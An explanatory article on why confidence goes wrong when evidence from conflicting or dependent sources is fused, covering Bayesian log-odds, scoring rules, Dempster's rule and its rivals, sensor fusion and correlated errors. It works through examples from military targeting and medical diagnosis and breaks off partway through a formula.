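# Calibration failures when AI systems fuse conflicting evidence for high-stakes judgments

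## What does it mean to fuse evidence, and when is the result calibrated?

Evidence fusion combines reports or measurements from several sources into one judgment with a stated confidence. A self-driving car's software fuses radar and camera readings to estimate how far away a cyclist is, and intelligence analysts fuse satellite images and intercepted calls. Language models now do a version of this when they answer a question from a stack of documents. Research on how to fuse evidence properly goes back to the 1970s, in fields as different as target tracking and forecasting. Much of it deals with sources that contradict each other, or that seem independent but copied the same original. In both cases, the stated confidence can be badly wrong.

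Suppose an analyst has three reports on whether a building is in military or civilian use, and considers the two equally likely before reading them. Each report comes from a different source, and each source is known to report "military" for 80% of military buildings and 20% of civilian ones. If all three sources report military use and worked independently, the analyst should be 98.5% sure that the building is military. If two of them copied the third, the analyst should be 80% sure. The figure is also 80% if the sources worked independently but one of them reports civilian use.

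### From three reports to one number

The two hypotheses are military use (M) and civilian use (C). The prior is the probability the analyst gives each hypothesis before reading anything, here one half, so the prior odds are 1:1. A report's likelihood ratio for a hypothesis is the probability of that report if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For M, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4 for a report of military use and 0.20/0.80 = 1/4 for a report of civilian use.

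Bayes' rule puts the probability of M after a report E at P(E | M) × P(M) / P(E), and the probability of C at P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E). Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds:

P(M | E) / P(C | E) = ( P(E | M) / P(E | C) ) × ( P(M) / P(C) )

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. One report of military use moves the analyst's odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 4/5.

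A second report brings in an assumption. The probability of getting both reports if the building is military is P(E1 | M) × P(E2 | E1, M), and the last factor asks how probable the second report is given that the first has already come in. Conditional independence means that, once the true use of the building is fixed, the first report makes no difference to the second: P(E2 | E1, M) = P(E2 | M), and likewise for C. This does not require the reports to be unrelated. Good sources agree often, because they are looking at the same building. The assumption is that they have no other reason to agree. Where it holds, the likelihood ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

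log-odds after = log-odds before + log LR1 + log LR2 + log LR3

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce noticed this additive property in 1878 and called the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence"; Alan Turing later found it independently, according to *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), a paper on an early medical expert system. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, compares the log-odds to the pointer of a balance, which rests at zero when nothing favours either side and moves one way or the other with each piece of evidence. The prior is then one more weight, already on the balance before any evidence is added.

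In base 2, the log odds in the building example are all whole numbers. Even odds are 0, a report of military use adds 2, and a report of civilian use subtracts 2. Three independent reports of military use therefore give log odds of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which is odds of 64:1 and a probability of 64/65, or about 0.985.

Copies need the general form of the rule, which *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) sets out: the weight of each new item has to take account of all the earlier ones. If the second source copies whatever the first one reported, its report is certain to match, whether the building is military or civilian. The likelihood ratio is 1/1, and its logarithm is 0. The third copy adds 0 as well. The total stays at 2, so the odds stay at 4:1 and the probability at 0.80. Anyone who adds 6 here is double counting, that is, treating one piece of information as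 several because it arrived by several routes. (The effective number of sources, meaning how many independent ones would carry the same information, is one.)

A two-to-one split among independent sources gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, which is again 0.80. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but an officer who receives only the figure 0.80 cannot tell whether it rests on one report or on three that disagree. The difference matters for what to do next, because in a split at least one source must be wrong, and someone can try to find out which.

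Fusing measured quantities has the same feature. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), works through an example in which two sensors measure the same position with bell-shaped (Gaussian) errors. If the error variances are a and b, the variance of the fused estimate is ab/(a + b), which does not depend on the readings. Two sensors that each have a typical error of 10 metres therefore give a fused error of about 7 metres, whether their readings are 5 metres apart or 500. To catch the 500-metre disagreement, an engineer needs a separate test that checks whether the gap between a reading and its predicted value is larger than the error model allows.

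### Calibration and how to score it

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its judgments are right, and overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than that rate. Both are properties of many judgments, so a single wrong verdict at 0.80 confidence is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

Suppose a system gives 100 verdicts at a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. It is overconfident at 0.9 and calibrated at 0.6. Expected calibration error summarizes the gaps between confidence and accuracy in one number. *GRACE* (2025), a benchmark for comparing the calibration of models and people, uses a version that sorts verdicts into ten equal ranges of confidence. It takes the absolute difference between the number of right answers and the sum of the stated confidences in each range, then adds up the differences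 and divides by the total number of verdicts. Here that gives (10 + 0)/200, or 0.05.

Two other scores are computed for each verdict, and lower is better for both. The Brier score (1950) is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. (Some versions sum this over all possible answers, which doubles it when there are two.) The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster does best on average by stating exactly the probability they believe. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy defined the idea in nearly those terms in 1968, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts.

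The building example shows how differently the Brier score and the log score treat overconfidence. Suppose software that assumes independence assesses 1,000 buildings where all three reports point to military use but are always copies of one original. It gives a probability of 0.985 every time and is right 800 times. Its average Brier score is 0.194, compared with 0.160 for the correct probability of 0.80 and 0.250 for answering fifty-fifty every time. Its log score is 0.847, compared with 0.500 for the correct probability and 0.693 for fifty-fifty. Double counting is therefore a moderate flaw in a useful tool by the Brier score, but it makes the tool worse than having no opinion by the log score. This is because the log score penalises a confident mistake far more heavily, and the penalty grows without limit as the confidence approaches certainty. Such reversals also occur in practice. *All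 Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) cites a finding by Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers that different proper scores can rank the same models differently.

A calibrated system is not necessarily useful. A system that always gives the base rate, meaning the overall share of buildings that are military, is perfectly calibrated but, in the words of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), "completely uninformative". It lacks sharpness, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define as the concentration of the forecasts. Forecasters can measure sharpness without knowing any outcomes, and the paper proposes that they maximise it "subject to calibration". It asks for both because flawed forecasters can pass the standard check, which looks at where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution. In a simulation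 with 10,000 outcomes, an ideal forecaster passed this check, but so did three flawed ones, including one who issued the same long-run average forecast every time and another whose every forecast was biased.

For yes-or-no questions, *Calibration in Context* (2026) splits the average Brier score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Discrimination is the credit for giving different probabilities to cases that really differ, and uncertainty is the score from always predicting the base rate. For example, another 1,000 buildings might each have three reports of military use, with the reports independent for 500 buildings and copies for the other 500. About 892 of the buildings would then be military, so the uncertainty term would be 0.096.

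| System | Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes independence throughout | 0.985 | 0.0085 | 0 | 0.105 |
| States the average for all | 0.892 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Separates copies from independent reports | 0.985 or 0.80 | 0 | 0.0085 | 0.088 |

The system in the middle row has an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence is wrong for every building on the list. It is too low where the reports are independent and too high where they are copies. The system would also lose its calibration if the mix changed. If copies made up 90% of the cases, its verdicts would be right about 82% of the time, but it would still state 89% confidence. To match the bottom row, it needs provenance, the record of where a piece of information first came from and how it travelled.

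### Four different troubles

Sources conflict when they support incompatible conclusions. They are dependent when their errors are linked, for instance because both copied a third source. Independent sources can conflict often even when nothing has gone wrong, though people easily confuse conflict with dependence, perhaps because they take agreement as a good sign and disagreement as a bad one. Three independent sources, each right 80% of the time, will split two to one in 48% of cases. When they do, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the fused probability of 0.80 is calibrated. It would be more suspicious if such sources never disagreed.

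Dependence, by contrast, cannot be detected from what the reports assert. Three copies of one report look the same as three independent reports that agree, and only provenance tells them apart. Conflict and dependence can also occur together. If two reports of military use share one origin and an independent third report points to civilian use, the correct sum is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, because the second report adds no new evidence. The odds are therefore even, but a system that counted all three reports as independent would give military use a probability of 0.80.

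The calculation above assumes that every source's 80% record still holds when sources conflict. If a sharp contradiction is a reason to doubt a source, the answer and the choice of fusion rule both change. Dempster's rule, for example, discards the contradictory part of the evidence and rescales the rest.

Bias is a persistent error in one direction, and it can occur with only one source. Suppose an image classifier tends to label walled compounds as military, so that it reports "military" for 80% of military buildings and 60% of civilian ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 0.80/0.60, or about 1.3, and a single report from it justifies a confidence of 0.57. A system that still uses a ratio of 4 will state a confidence of 0.80. The ratio it uses is miscalibrated before any evidence is fused. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*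 (2025) makes the general point that a likelihood ratio from a statistical model should be called a weight of evidence only if it is calibrated, which is not guaranteed.

A stale report was accurate when it was written, but the world has changed since. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the building has switched use since the report, whether to or from military use. A report of military use that supported a confidence of 0.80 then supports only 0.65 now. If the chance of a switch is one in two, the report gives no evidence either way. Robots face the same problem over milliseconds. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a radar reading taken at 1.000 seconds arrives at 1.030 seconds, and a filter that applies it at the time of arrival shifts the whole estimate.

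The textbook treats these problems separately because each has its own remedy. A filter can estimate a sensor's bias as another unknown alongside the position, and it can insert a late reading at the time the sensor took it. The test on the size of the gap handles contradictory readings. Unknown dependence is the hardest problem because no single reading looks abnormal. The textbook's fallback for it is conservative fusion, which guarantees that the stated uncertainty is at least as large as the true one.

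Working systems often use cruder methods. *Odometry-Aided Real-Time Mapping for Underwater Robots Using Forward-Looking Sonar* (2026) describes a robot that maps its surroundings by adding a fixed log-likelihood ratio to a map cell whenever the sonar gets an echo from it. The software adds to each cell at most once per sonar frame, "to prevent confidence inflation", and caps the cell's total. The paper states that the method treats successive frames as approximately independent and that the fixed ratio is a chosen weight, not a measured detection rate. Such a cap limits the effect of double counting, but it does not make the result a calibrated probability.

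### What a targeting system combines

An intelligence or targeting system draws on satellite and drone imagery, intercepted radio and telephone traffic, and human reports from informants, patrols and allied services. It also uses databases of earlier judgments about places and people, and open sources such as news articles and social media posts. These sources are often not independent of one another, although they appear to be. A database entry may rest on an old image, and a news article may quote the same official whose remarks an informant passed on.

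The best-documented current example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting, built by Palantir. According to CSIS's think tank explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. The sources include drone video, two kinds of radar, signals intelligence and documents. The system shows them on one map, whereas analysts used to carry printouts between terminals. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, and quotes a Pentagon official crediting the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war.

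"Fusion" in these accounts mostly means bringing data together in one place. CSIS describes a shared map, automatic labels on possible targets and a ranked list of aircraft or weapons for a strike, with people checking the labels. It does not describe a rule that turns 179 sources into a probability. The software and the person looking at the screen may therefore each do part of the combining described in the building example, and either could double-count evidence.

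Maven's data fusion predates its use of language models, according to Defense One (2026), which describes Anthropic's model Claude as an add-on that helped to coordinate other modules and did not itself recommend targets. CSIS describes a larger role for the models. Analysts can question them in plain language, and a former Maven technology chief said that they can take in thousands of detections from image-recognition software and find patterns across time. The two descriptions are compatible, and even in Defense One's, a model summarises or passes on what other components produced. The Pentagon has since dropped Claude after a dispute over contract terms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Maven's users were working with versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

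A language model can also state its confidence in words or figures, and that confidence need not come from a calculation like the sum of log-odds above. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, put trivia questions to Qwen3-8B, a model far smaller than those now in military use, and measured its confidence in its own answers. The confidences bunched near the top of the scale, well above the rate of correct answers. No cut-off would pass an acceptable share of the right answers without also passing about 24% of the wrong ones. Their explanation is that a model with little information about a claim tends to accept it because it appears in the prompt. In their example, a model gives 60% confidence to each of two birth years for the same person. A model that treated the building the same way would give 0.60 for military use to an analyst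 who asked about military use, and 0.60 for civilian use to one who asked about civilian use. Their method has the model rate the rival claims as well and divides each confidence by the total, which would lower both figures to 0.50.

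## Why can fusion rules give a confident answer when sources contradict each other?

Most fusion rules end by dividing every figure by the total so that the results add up to one. This step can hide a contradiction between sources. If two sources agree on almost nothing, the division scales up the little they agree on until it adds up to one, and the output doesn't show how small it was. The best-known case involves Dempster's rule, and researchers have argued since 1979 about whether to blame the rule or its inputs. The standard formula for fusing two measurements can also hide disagreement.

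### Belief mass and Dempster's rule

In ordinary probability, a source must divide all its confidence among individual hypotheses. Belief functions, which grew out of papers by the statistician Arthur Dempster in 1967 and 1968 and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer, let a source leave some of it undivided. The source starts from a list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and spreads a total of 1 over subsets of that list. The amount on each subset is called its belief mass, written m. For example, if an informant reports military use but the analyst trusts the informant only 60%, the report might contribute a mass of 0.6 on "military" and 0.4 on "military or civilian". The 0.4 means "don't know", which is different from putting 0.2 on each hypothesis.

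To combine two sources, Dempster's rule takes every pair of subsets, one from each source, and multiplies their masses. The product goes to whatever the two subsets have in common. Some pairs have nothing in common, and their products add up to the conflict, K:

K = sum of m1(Y) × m2(Z) over all pairs where Y and Z do not overlap

The rule throws this part away and rescales the rest:

m(X) = [ sum of m1(Y) × m2(Z) over all pairs whose overlap is exactly X ] / (1 − K)

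Suppose two independent sources, each right 80% of the time, both report military use. Each report puts 0.8 on military and 0.2 on civilian. Multiplying the matching values gives 0.64 for military and 0.04 for civilian, and the remaining 0.32 is the conflict, K. Dempster's rule discards K and rescales the rest, so the mass on military use is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94. Bayes' rule gives the same figure from even prior odds, since two likelihood ratios of 4 make odds of 16:1. In *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) prove that the two rules agree when every source puts all its mass on single hypotheses, provided that the prior enters once, as a separate item of evidence, and the other items are likelihoods rescaled to add up to one.

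The rule gives the same result whatever order the sources are combined in, which suits software that receives reports one at a time. Shafer, in *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40*, recalls that US federal agencies widely deployed a system by John Lowrance that used the rule to combine intelligence analysts' arguments.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh raised the standard objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to tumour. They overlap only on tumour, which gets a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Every other pair of diagnoses is contradictory, so K, the total mass in conflict, is 0.9999. The rule discards that conflict and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives tumour a mass of 1.

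Both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely, but the combined verdict is that the patient certainly has one. The answer would still be 1 if each doctor had given a tumour one chance in a million instead of 0.01.

An engineer might reply that a K of 0.9999 is a warning, and that software could simply refuse to combine such sources. Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, built an example to block that reply. There are three hypotheses, A, B and C:

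| Subset | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | 0 |
| A or B | 1 − a | b1 |
| C | 0 | 1 − b1 − b2 |
| A, B or C | 0 | b2 |

Source 1 assigns no mass to C, so all of source 2's mass on C counts as conflict, and K = 1 − b1 − b2. Source 2's other two subsets both contain A and B, so intersecting them with source 1's subsets leaves source 1's subsets unchanged. The remaining products add up to a(b1 + b2) on A and (1 − a)(b1 + b2) on "A or B". Dividing by 1 − K, which is b1 + b2, gives a and 1 − a, the same figures source 1 started with, regardless of what source 2 reported.

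Suppose a building is a barracks, a depot or a clinic. One source puts 0.7 on barracks and 0.3 on "barracks or depot". The other puts 0.9 on clinic, 0.05 on "barracks or depot" and 0.05 on "don't know". The fused result is 0.7 for barracks, 0.3 for "barracks or depot" and 0 for clinic, with the conflict K at 0.9. If the second source had put only 0.1 on clinic and split the rest between its other two options, K would drop to 0.1 but the fused result would be the same. Little goes wrong in that case, because the second source gave clinic little support, but someone who sees only the fused result can't tell which case produced it.

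### Is the rule at fault, or the inputs?

Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the strange diagnosis comes from the way Zadeh modelled the situation. By giving concussion a zero, the first doctor rules it out altogether rather than just calling it unlikely, and the second doctor does the same with meningitis. If both are right, tumour is the only disease left, and certainty is the correct answer.

Doctors who give a diagnosis zero probability seldom mean that it is impossible. If each doctor moved 0.001 from their leading diagnosis to the one they had given zero, meningitis and concussion would each get a product of 0.989 × 0.001 = 0.000989, against 0.0001 for tumour. Rescaling would then give tumour a probability of about 0.05. For tumour to remain more likely than not, each doctor would have to give the other's diagnosis less than about one chance in 20,000. Few people could say whether they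 meant zero or a chance of about that size, yet the result depends on which they meant.

Discounting makes a similar correction to a whole source at once. If α is the source's reliability, Martin (2010), in *Theory of belief functions*, gives the formula as:

m′(X) = α × m(X) for every subset X except the full list

m′(full list) = 1 − α × (1 − m(full list))

Discounting each doctor by 10% (α = 0.9) changes the first doctor's masses to 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on tumour and 0.1 on "don't know". Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and tumour about 0.01, with 0.05 left undecided. The size of the discount matters less than applying one, since even a 1% discount gives tumour only 0.015. In the barracks example, discounting both sources by 10% raises the clinic from zero to 0.30.

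Xu and colleagues defend the rule in the Tchamova and Dezert example along the same lines. The second source assigns no belief to A or B separately, so only the first source distinguishes between them, and it has already excluded C. The output follows if the first source is fully reliable. They accept that this assumption is a limitation and point out that Bayes' rule shares it. Suppose an analyst's records show that a source has never reported "civilian" for a military building, so the analyst sets that probability to zero. The next "civilian" report then has a likelihood ratio of zero for military use. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if that report is mistaken, it will outweigh any number of correct ones that follow.

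Tchamova and Dezert had considered and rejected this defence. In their view, a source's zero reflects only that source's knowledge and should not overrule the other sources. The two camps seem closer than their tone suggests, since neither thinks a fallible source's zero should be final. They disagree about whether the zero should be softened by the person preparing the inputs or by the rule. The defenders have the stronger mathematical argument, but their answer leaves a lot to whoever builds the system. Software that rounds a tiny probability down to zero can recreate Zadeh's example even though nobody has ruled anything out.

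Another dispute between the same researchers concerns a different mistake with inputs. The prior probability of a hypothesis is 0.2, and three independent observations, each taken alone, would move it to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Xu and colleagues calculate a joint probability of 0.73. Entering the three figures directly into Dempster's rule gives 0.14, because each figure already includes the low prior and the rule counts it three times. The mistake is easy to make with image classifiers, whose outputs usually reflect how common each category was in their training data.

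### Rules that put the conflict somewhere else

The critics have proposed many replacements, most of which differ from Dempster's rule only in what they do with K. Florentin Smarandache and Jean Dezert introduced a family that hands the conflict back to the hypotheses involved. In the version known as PCR5 (proportional conflict redistribution, rule 5), each contradictory product returns to the two subsets that produced it, in proportion to the masses they contributed:

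m(X) = m12(X) + sum over every Y that does not overlap X of [ m1(X)² × m2(Y) / (m1(X) + m2(Y)) + m2(X)² × m1(Y) / (m2(X) + m1(Y)) ]

Here m12(X) is the product of the two sources' masses for X before rescaling, which is 0.0001 for tumour. The contradiction between the first doctor's tumour and the second doctor's concussion adds 0.01² × 0.99 / (0.01 + 0.99), or about 0.0001, and the contradiction between the first doctor's meningitis and the second doctor's tumour adds the same. Tumour therefore ends at about 0.0003, and meningitis and concussion get almost exactly half each. In the barracks example, PCR5 gives clinic 0.56 and barracks 0.35, so the second source does affect the result.

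Ronald Yager's rule moves all of the conflict to "don't know". Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule moves each contradictory product to the union of the two subsets, so if one source supports meningitis and the other supports concussion, their product goes to "meningitis or concussion". *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* explains that this second rule assumes both sources are reliable when they agree and at least one is right when they conflict.

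Philippe Smets preferred a version of Dempster's rule that does not rescale and instead leaves the conflict on the empty set, meaning on none of the listed hypotheses. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, note that this version still assumes every source is reliable and independent.

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
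| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Dempster, zeros replaced by 0.001 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 | – |
| Dempster, both doctors discounted by 10% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 on "don't know" |
| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | – |
| Simple average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | – |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "don't know" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0198 on the pairs with tumour |
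| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |

Yager's answer reflects the conflict but loses the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely. Dubois and Prade's answer preserves that agreement, because at most 0.02 of the mass is compatible with a tumour.

Smets's rule keeps conflict visible as mass on the empty set, but this mass grows as sources accumulate, even when they agree. Two sources that each put 0.8 on military use agree completely, yet combining them leaves 0.32 on the empty set. With ten such sources the figure is 0.89. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* identifies this drift towards 1 as the rule's main drawback, because a user cannot tell a real problem from the effect of many combinations. Martin, in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, goes further and argues that the mass on the empty set is not really a measure of conflict.

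### More intuitive, or better calibrated?

The table's values for tumour range from 0.0001 to 1, and Zadeh's example cannot show which is right. Finding out would require many patients whose doctors disagreed in this way and whose true diagnosis later became known. Most comparisons of the rules use other criteria. *A new generalization of the proportional conflict redistribution rule* (2008) runs several rules on random data and counts how often they lead to different decisions. The difference could be very small, and the paper recommends its own variant, PCR6, as "more intuitive" than PCR5. *Definition of evidence fusion rules on the basis of Referee Functions* (2009) finds no clear framework for comparing rules. *Contradiction measures and specificity degrees of basic belief assignments* (2011) stated that "no real measures have been used to evaluate the combination rules". It proposed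 measuring specificity, which is higher when a rule puts more mass on small subsets, whether or not the result is correct.

*A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, by Dezert, Tchamova and Han, tried to test Dempster's rule with an electrical circuit. Two branches fed three lamps, one for each diagnosis, and the currents in each branch matched one doctor's figures (0.9 and 0.1 in this version). With both branches on, the lamps for the two leading diagnoses each drew about 45% of the current and the tumour lamp about 10%. The paper concludes that nature contradicts Dempster's rule. But currents that meet in a lamp add up, so the circuit computes an average by design, and the experiment doesn't compare the result with any patient's actual illness.

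A more recent proposal is weaker still. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk, 2025) would replace belief masses with degrees of possibility and combine two sources by taking the lower degree for each hypothesis. It reports a combined possibility of 1 for meningitis, 1 for concussion and 0.01 for tumour. But its formula gives 0 for both meningitis and concussion, because the second doctor considers meningitis impossible and the first considers concussion impossible. Only tumour stays above zero. The paper's axioms also require at least one hypothesis to have a possibility of 1, so rescaling would raise tumour to 1 and bring back the verdict the proposal was meant to avoid.

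The building example allows a fairer comparison because it specifies how often each kind of building is military. The table below compares three rules on sources that are each right 80% of the time, again with even prior odds. PCR6 gives the same result as PCR5 for two sources and can combine three at once.

| Reports | Share of buildings that are military | Dempster | PCR6 | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
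| Two independent reports of military use | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| One report of military use and a copy of it | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Three independent reports, two military and one civilian | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Dempster's rule is exactly calibrated whenever the reports are independent, including when they conflict. PCR6 is too cautious in those cases and too confident when reports are copies. PCR5 has an additional problem if software applies it to two sources at a time, because the three-report case then comes out at 0.57 or 0.72, depending on which reports are combined first. Dempster's rule is still not safe, since real sources may well be less accurate than the 80% in their records. But switching rules because of Zadeh's example makes calibration worse in ordinary cases, and the critics have not measured what the switch gains in unusual ones.

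Current machine-learning papers often treat Dempster's rule as a protection against overconfidence. A typical example is *Divide and Conquer* (2026), a paper on detecting deepfakes, which uses the rule to combine two views of an image and criticises averaging for smoothing over their disagreements. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) does give a calibration figure, reporting that expected calibration error fell from 0.153 to 0.042. It attributes the improvement to the rule being close to Bayes' rule when the inputs are only weakly correlated, and its proof requires each input to be calibrated already. It also notes that opinions of 0.9 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.9 fuse to an even split, so disagreement lowers confidence. That is true with two hypotheses, but Zadeh's example needs a third, which neither source favours and neither has excluded.

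*A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) criticizes existing methods of this kind for assuming that adding more certain opinions always reduces uncertainty. Dempster's rule behaves this way. If two sources leave u1 and u2 on "don't know", the combined figure is u1 × u2 / (1 − K), which can never exceed the smaller of the two. The discounted doctors each left 0.10 on "don't know", and the combined figure fell to 0.053 even though they contradicted each other. Discounting removed the false certainty about the tumour, but the rule still lowered uncertainty when the sources conflicted.

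### Two measurements that cannot both be right

Sensor fusion has no list of diagnoses, yet the same thing happens. Suppose two independent sensors measure a vehicle's position along a road. One puts it at 0 and the other at 10, each with an error variance of 1. The standard fusion formula, which the Kalman filter uses, weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

fused position = (a/A + b/B) / (1/A + 1/B)

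With a = 0, b = 10 and A = B = 1, the fused position is 5. The variance is 0.5, as it would be for any two readings from these sensors. The fused estimate is therefore more certain than either reading, even though 5 is five standard deviations from both and each reading makes it very unlikely. The rule selects 5 for the same reason that the tumour was selected, which is that the two sources together reject it least. Multiplying the two bell curves also produces a constant that measures how well they agree and corresponds to 1 − K. Rescaling removes this constant, even though here it is about 70 billion times smaller than it would be for two identical readings.

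To test the gap before fusing, Bochardt and Uhlmann (2010), in *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU)*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which in one dimension is:

d² = (a − b)² / (A + B)

If both stated variances are right and the errors are independent and Gaussian, d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each dimension measured. In one dimension it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so two sensors with variance 1 should rarely differ by more than about 2.8. Here d² is 100/2 = 50, and the chance of a value that high is less than two in a trillion. At least one sensor's reported position or stated variance is almost certainly wrong.

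Someone still has to choose the threshold. At 3.84, a system that compares 10,000 pairs of fault-free readings will wrongly flag about 500. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more faulty readings through. Bochardt and Uhlmann stress that no general formula can separate a fault from an unlikely event, because what a fault looks like depends on the application. The test also misses copied readings, because the gap between them is zero.

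Once the test has failed, the system needs something to report. Covariance intersection, which guards against unknown dependence, is no help because it takes each estimate to be sound. Covariance union assumes only that at least one of them is. It looks for a position u and the smallest variance U that would be large enough whichever sensor turned out to be right:

U ≥ A + (u − a)²

U ≥ B + (u − b)²

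For the two sensors, the best u is 5, and U is 1 + 25 = 26. The standard deviation rises from 0.7 under ordinary fusion to 5.1, so the 95% range is about −5 to 15, which includes both readings.

Suppose a third, independent sensor with variance 1 then puts the vehicle at 0.5. A system that had fused the first two readings in the ordinary way would move its estimate to 3.5, with a variance of 0.33, even though two of its three sensors place the vehicle within half a unit of 0. A system that had used covariance union would give the new reading much more weight than its earlier estimate and move to 0.67, with a variance of 0.96. Until the third reading arrives, though, covariance union still displays a position of 5, where neither sensor detected the vehicle. Only the variance of 26 indicates the conflict, so anyone who acts on the position alone will miss it.

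## What happens to confidence when sources share an origin?

Averaging several estimates helps because their errors partly cancel. Errors with a common cause don't cancel, however many estimates contain them. Exact copies are the extreme case, and in the building example they added nothing. More often, estimates are only partly dependent. Ten analysts may each measure a vehicle's position separately, but if they all use one satellite image that is slightly misaligned with the map, all ten will be off in the same direction. Software that treats their estimates as independent reports higher confidence with each one added, even though its accuracy soon stops improving.

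### What ten dependent sources are worth

Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity, each with error variance s². The correlation r between two sources' errors is the average product of the two errors divided by s². It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n squared errors, which average s² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different errors, which average r × s² each. So:

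variance of the average = [ n s² + n(n − 1) r s² ] / n² = s² × [ 1 + (n − 1) r ] / n

With independent sources it would be s²/n. The effective number of sources is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. As the number of sources n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of sources is equivalent to more than 2 independent ones. If each source's error has variance s², it can be split into a shared part with variance r × s² and a private part with variance (1 − r) × s². The effective number has a limit because averaging more sources shrinks the private part towards zero but doesn't change the shared part.

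If each of the ten analysts has a typical error of 10 metres, software that assumes independence will calculate a typical error of 3.2 metres for their average, but the true figure is 7.4 metres. The software's 95% interval extends 6.2 metres to either side, and with Gaussian errors it contains the true position only about 60% of the time.

| Correlation | Worth of 10 sources | Worth of 100 sources | Coverage of a "95%" interval, 10 sources | Coverage, 100 sources |
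|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 84% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 60% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 48% | 16% |

If the errors of a hundred sources have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the sources together are about as informative as nine independent ones. If a system treats them as independent, adding more sources makes its calibration worse, because its stated interval keeps narrowing after the true error has levelled off.

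In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this equivalence for errors with a joint normal distribution and set bounds on the precision that dependent sources can reach. They also found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. At r = 0.5, the second source adds a third of an independent source, the third adds a sixth, and the tenth adds less than a fiftieth. The full title of a 1991 follow-up paper, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, calls the result "surprising".

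An analyst cannot detect the shared error from the scatter of the ten estimates, because the scatter comes only from the private errors. For the same total variance, a larger shared error makes the sources agree more closely. At r = 0.5, a standard 95% interval based on the observed scatter would contain the true position just under half the time.

Dependence does much less harm when its size is known. Take two estimates, a with error variance A = 1 and b with error variance B = 4, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their covariance C, the average product of the two errors, is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. A formula by the engineers Bar-Shalom and Campo gives the best weights:

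weight on a = (B − C) / (A + B − 2C), and weight on b = 1 − weight on a

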